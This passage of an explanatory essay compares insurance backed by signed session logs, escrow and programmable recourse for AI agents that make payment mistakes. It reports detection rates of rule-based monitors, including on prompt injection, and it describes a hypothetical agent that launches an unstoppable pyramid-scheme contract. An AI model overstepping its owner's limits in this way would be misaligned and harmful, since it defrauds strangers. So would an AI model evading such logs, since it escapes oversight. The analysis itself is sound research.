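2. As the agent works, software records each tool call and its result. After each record, it signs a hash of everything so far and sends it to the user. It also puts such hashes on the blockchain from time to time, while the provider keeps the records themselves private.
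3. The firm notices the duplicate and files a claim, together with a bond that discourages unfounded claims.
4. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier. The verifier checks it against the hashes and runs the rule on it.
5. If the agent broke the promise, the contract pays the firm $900 and returns its bond. If not, the provider gets the bond.

If the provider sends no record, or one that doesn't match the hashes, the firm wins the dispute. This removes the provider's usual advantage, since it gains nothing by losing or altering the evidence.

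Hua and colleagues tested such rules on 709 benchmark runs that contained a violation. The rules detected at least one violation in 63.6% of these runs, and in 79.8% when the researchers changed the software so that agents recorded approvals and other relevant facts in a structured form. The rules raised false alarms in 6.7% of the 298 runs without a violation, or 7.4% with the structured records.

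Detection rates varied widely between tasks. On AgentDojo, where violations were successful prompt injections, the rules detected about 93%. On a customer-service benchmark, they detected 18% at first and 60% with the better records, because customers had given their consent in ordinary conversation. AgentDojo accounted for 60% of all violations, so a different mix of tasks could have produced a much lower average. On the other two benchmarks, three language models decided by majority vote which runs contained violations. People who checked a sample of 30 runs from each agreed with the vote on 27 runs in one sample and 24 in the other.

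The false alarms could be expensive because most sessions presumably contain no violation. If 1% of 10,000 sessions did, then at the rates with structured records, the rules would detect about 80 of the 100 violations and raise about 730 false alarms. If users claimed $900 for every alarm, roughly nine tenths of the payouts would be for agents that had done nothing wrong. Many false alarms came from rules that missed permission given in ordinary language, such as a user's request to email hotel details to his wife. A narrow rule about invoice numbers should do better, but the provider would need to test it before agreeing to pay claims based on it.

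The design assumes that the provider has correctly installed the recording software at every point where the agent can act, that the agent can't bypass or alter the software, that the verifier is honest, and that the blockchain works. Hua and colleagues limit the design to objective rules, such as "never pay an account outside this list." That excludes rules such as "never make a foolish purchase," which leaves the same gap as American Express's protection.

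Even with all these assumptions, the payout may not match the loss because it is fixed. A $90 duplicate would earn the same $900 as a $900 duplicate. A user could exploit this by tricking the agent into a small violation. Hua and colleagues would allow this because they think an agent should keep its promises even when tricked. The reserve can also run out. If it held enough for ten payouts, it could not cover a fault that affected a thousand users. A dishonest provider could also break its own promise and claim the reserve before its customers did.

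The insurance also needs a provider other than the user. Hua and colleagues suggest that a payment rule could have flagged the accidental transfer by the bot Lobstar Wilde, but Nik Pash ran the bot himself, so any compensation would have come from his own deposit.

A wallet can enforce in advance many of the promises that are easiest to insure. Hua and colleagues' sample payment rule requires an approved merchant and an amount under a cap, and the bookkeeping firm's session key already checks both. Refusing a payment that breaks the rule is better than claiming compensation for it later. Insurance adds more for harm that no wallet could prevent, such as deleted files or a message sent to the wrong person. Recording a session cost less than one cent in Hua and colleagues' tests, so providers could apply it to ordinary work.

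### Holding the money until delivery

Escrow is simpler because it delays the payment until somebody confirms that it is due. The firm's agent sends the $900 to a contract or a neutral company. If the storekeeper confirms a delivery for that order within 14 days, the supplier receives the money. Otherwise, the money returns to the firm. The second payment for the same paper would come back automatically, since the storekeeper would have no second delivery to confirm. The agent must not be able to confirm deliveries itself.

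Escrow needs no record of the agent's behaviour and no rule about what it did wrong, and the refund always equals the payment. However, somebody still has to report the delivery truthfully. The default when the storekeeper forgets to report also decides who bears the risk. The supplier may go unpaid for paper it delivered if the money returns to the firm, while the firm may pay for paper it never received if the money is released.

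Waiting 14 days for $900 costs the supplier about $3.45 if it borrows at 10% a year. That is cheap for an office paper order, especially since many suppliers already wait 30 days for payment. A 14-day wait would make no sense for a five-cent lookup, and it doesn't protect the firm when a purchase arrives exactly as ordered but was never needed.

### Does cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm?

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that agents with access to cryptocurrency can cause kinds of harm that agents using ordinary money cannot. They identify three routes to this harm. Autonomy means no bank can stop or reverse what the agent does. Anonymity means victims may be unable to trace an address to the agent or its owner. Automaticity means a smart contract can pay strangers for their help without either side having to trust the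 other.

Their main example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if the owner switches off the agent, the contract may keep taking money from new victims, and it may be impossible to delete. These victims have no agreement with the owner, a bank or the agent's provider, so the terms and deposits described above would not help them.

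Marino and Juels acknowledge several objections. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can act as points of control, as Denton also notes, and networks have occasionally reversed their history. Developers can also build recourse into the money itself, through transactions that the payer can reverse for a limited time or contracts with an emergency stop. Marino and Juels reply that such features make the harm less severe, which is why they recommend research into several of them. They add that an agent can learn to avoid the exchanges and stablecoins with the strictest controls.

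The claim of a new kind of harm seems too strong for a mistaken $900 payment, since cash is just as hard to recover and a bank transfer to a bankrupt supplier is not much easier. The claim is more convincing for the pyramid scheme, because bank accounts have no close equivalent to a contract that keeps working after its creator has gone.

Programmable recourse also protects an agent's owner much better than it protects strangers. The bookkeeping firm can restrict its agent to an escrow contract or a reversible token, and the wallet will then reject other kinds of payment. But nobody can impose that restriction on an agent whose owner wants to defraud people. Reversibility can also delay the firm's own purchases. If the firm can take back a payment for three days, its supplier may not ship the paper until those days have passed.
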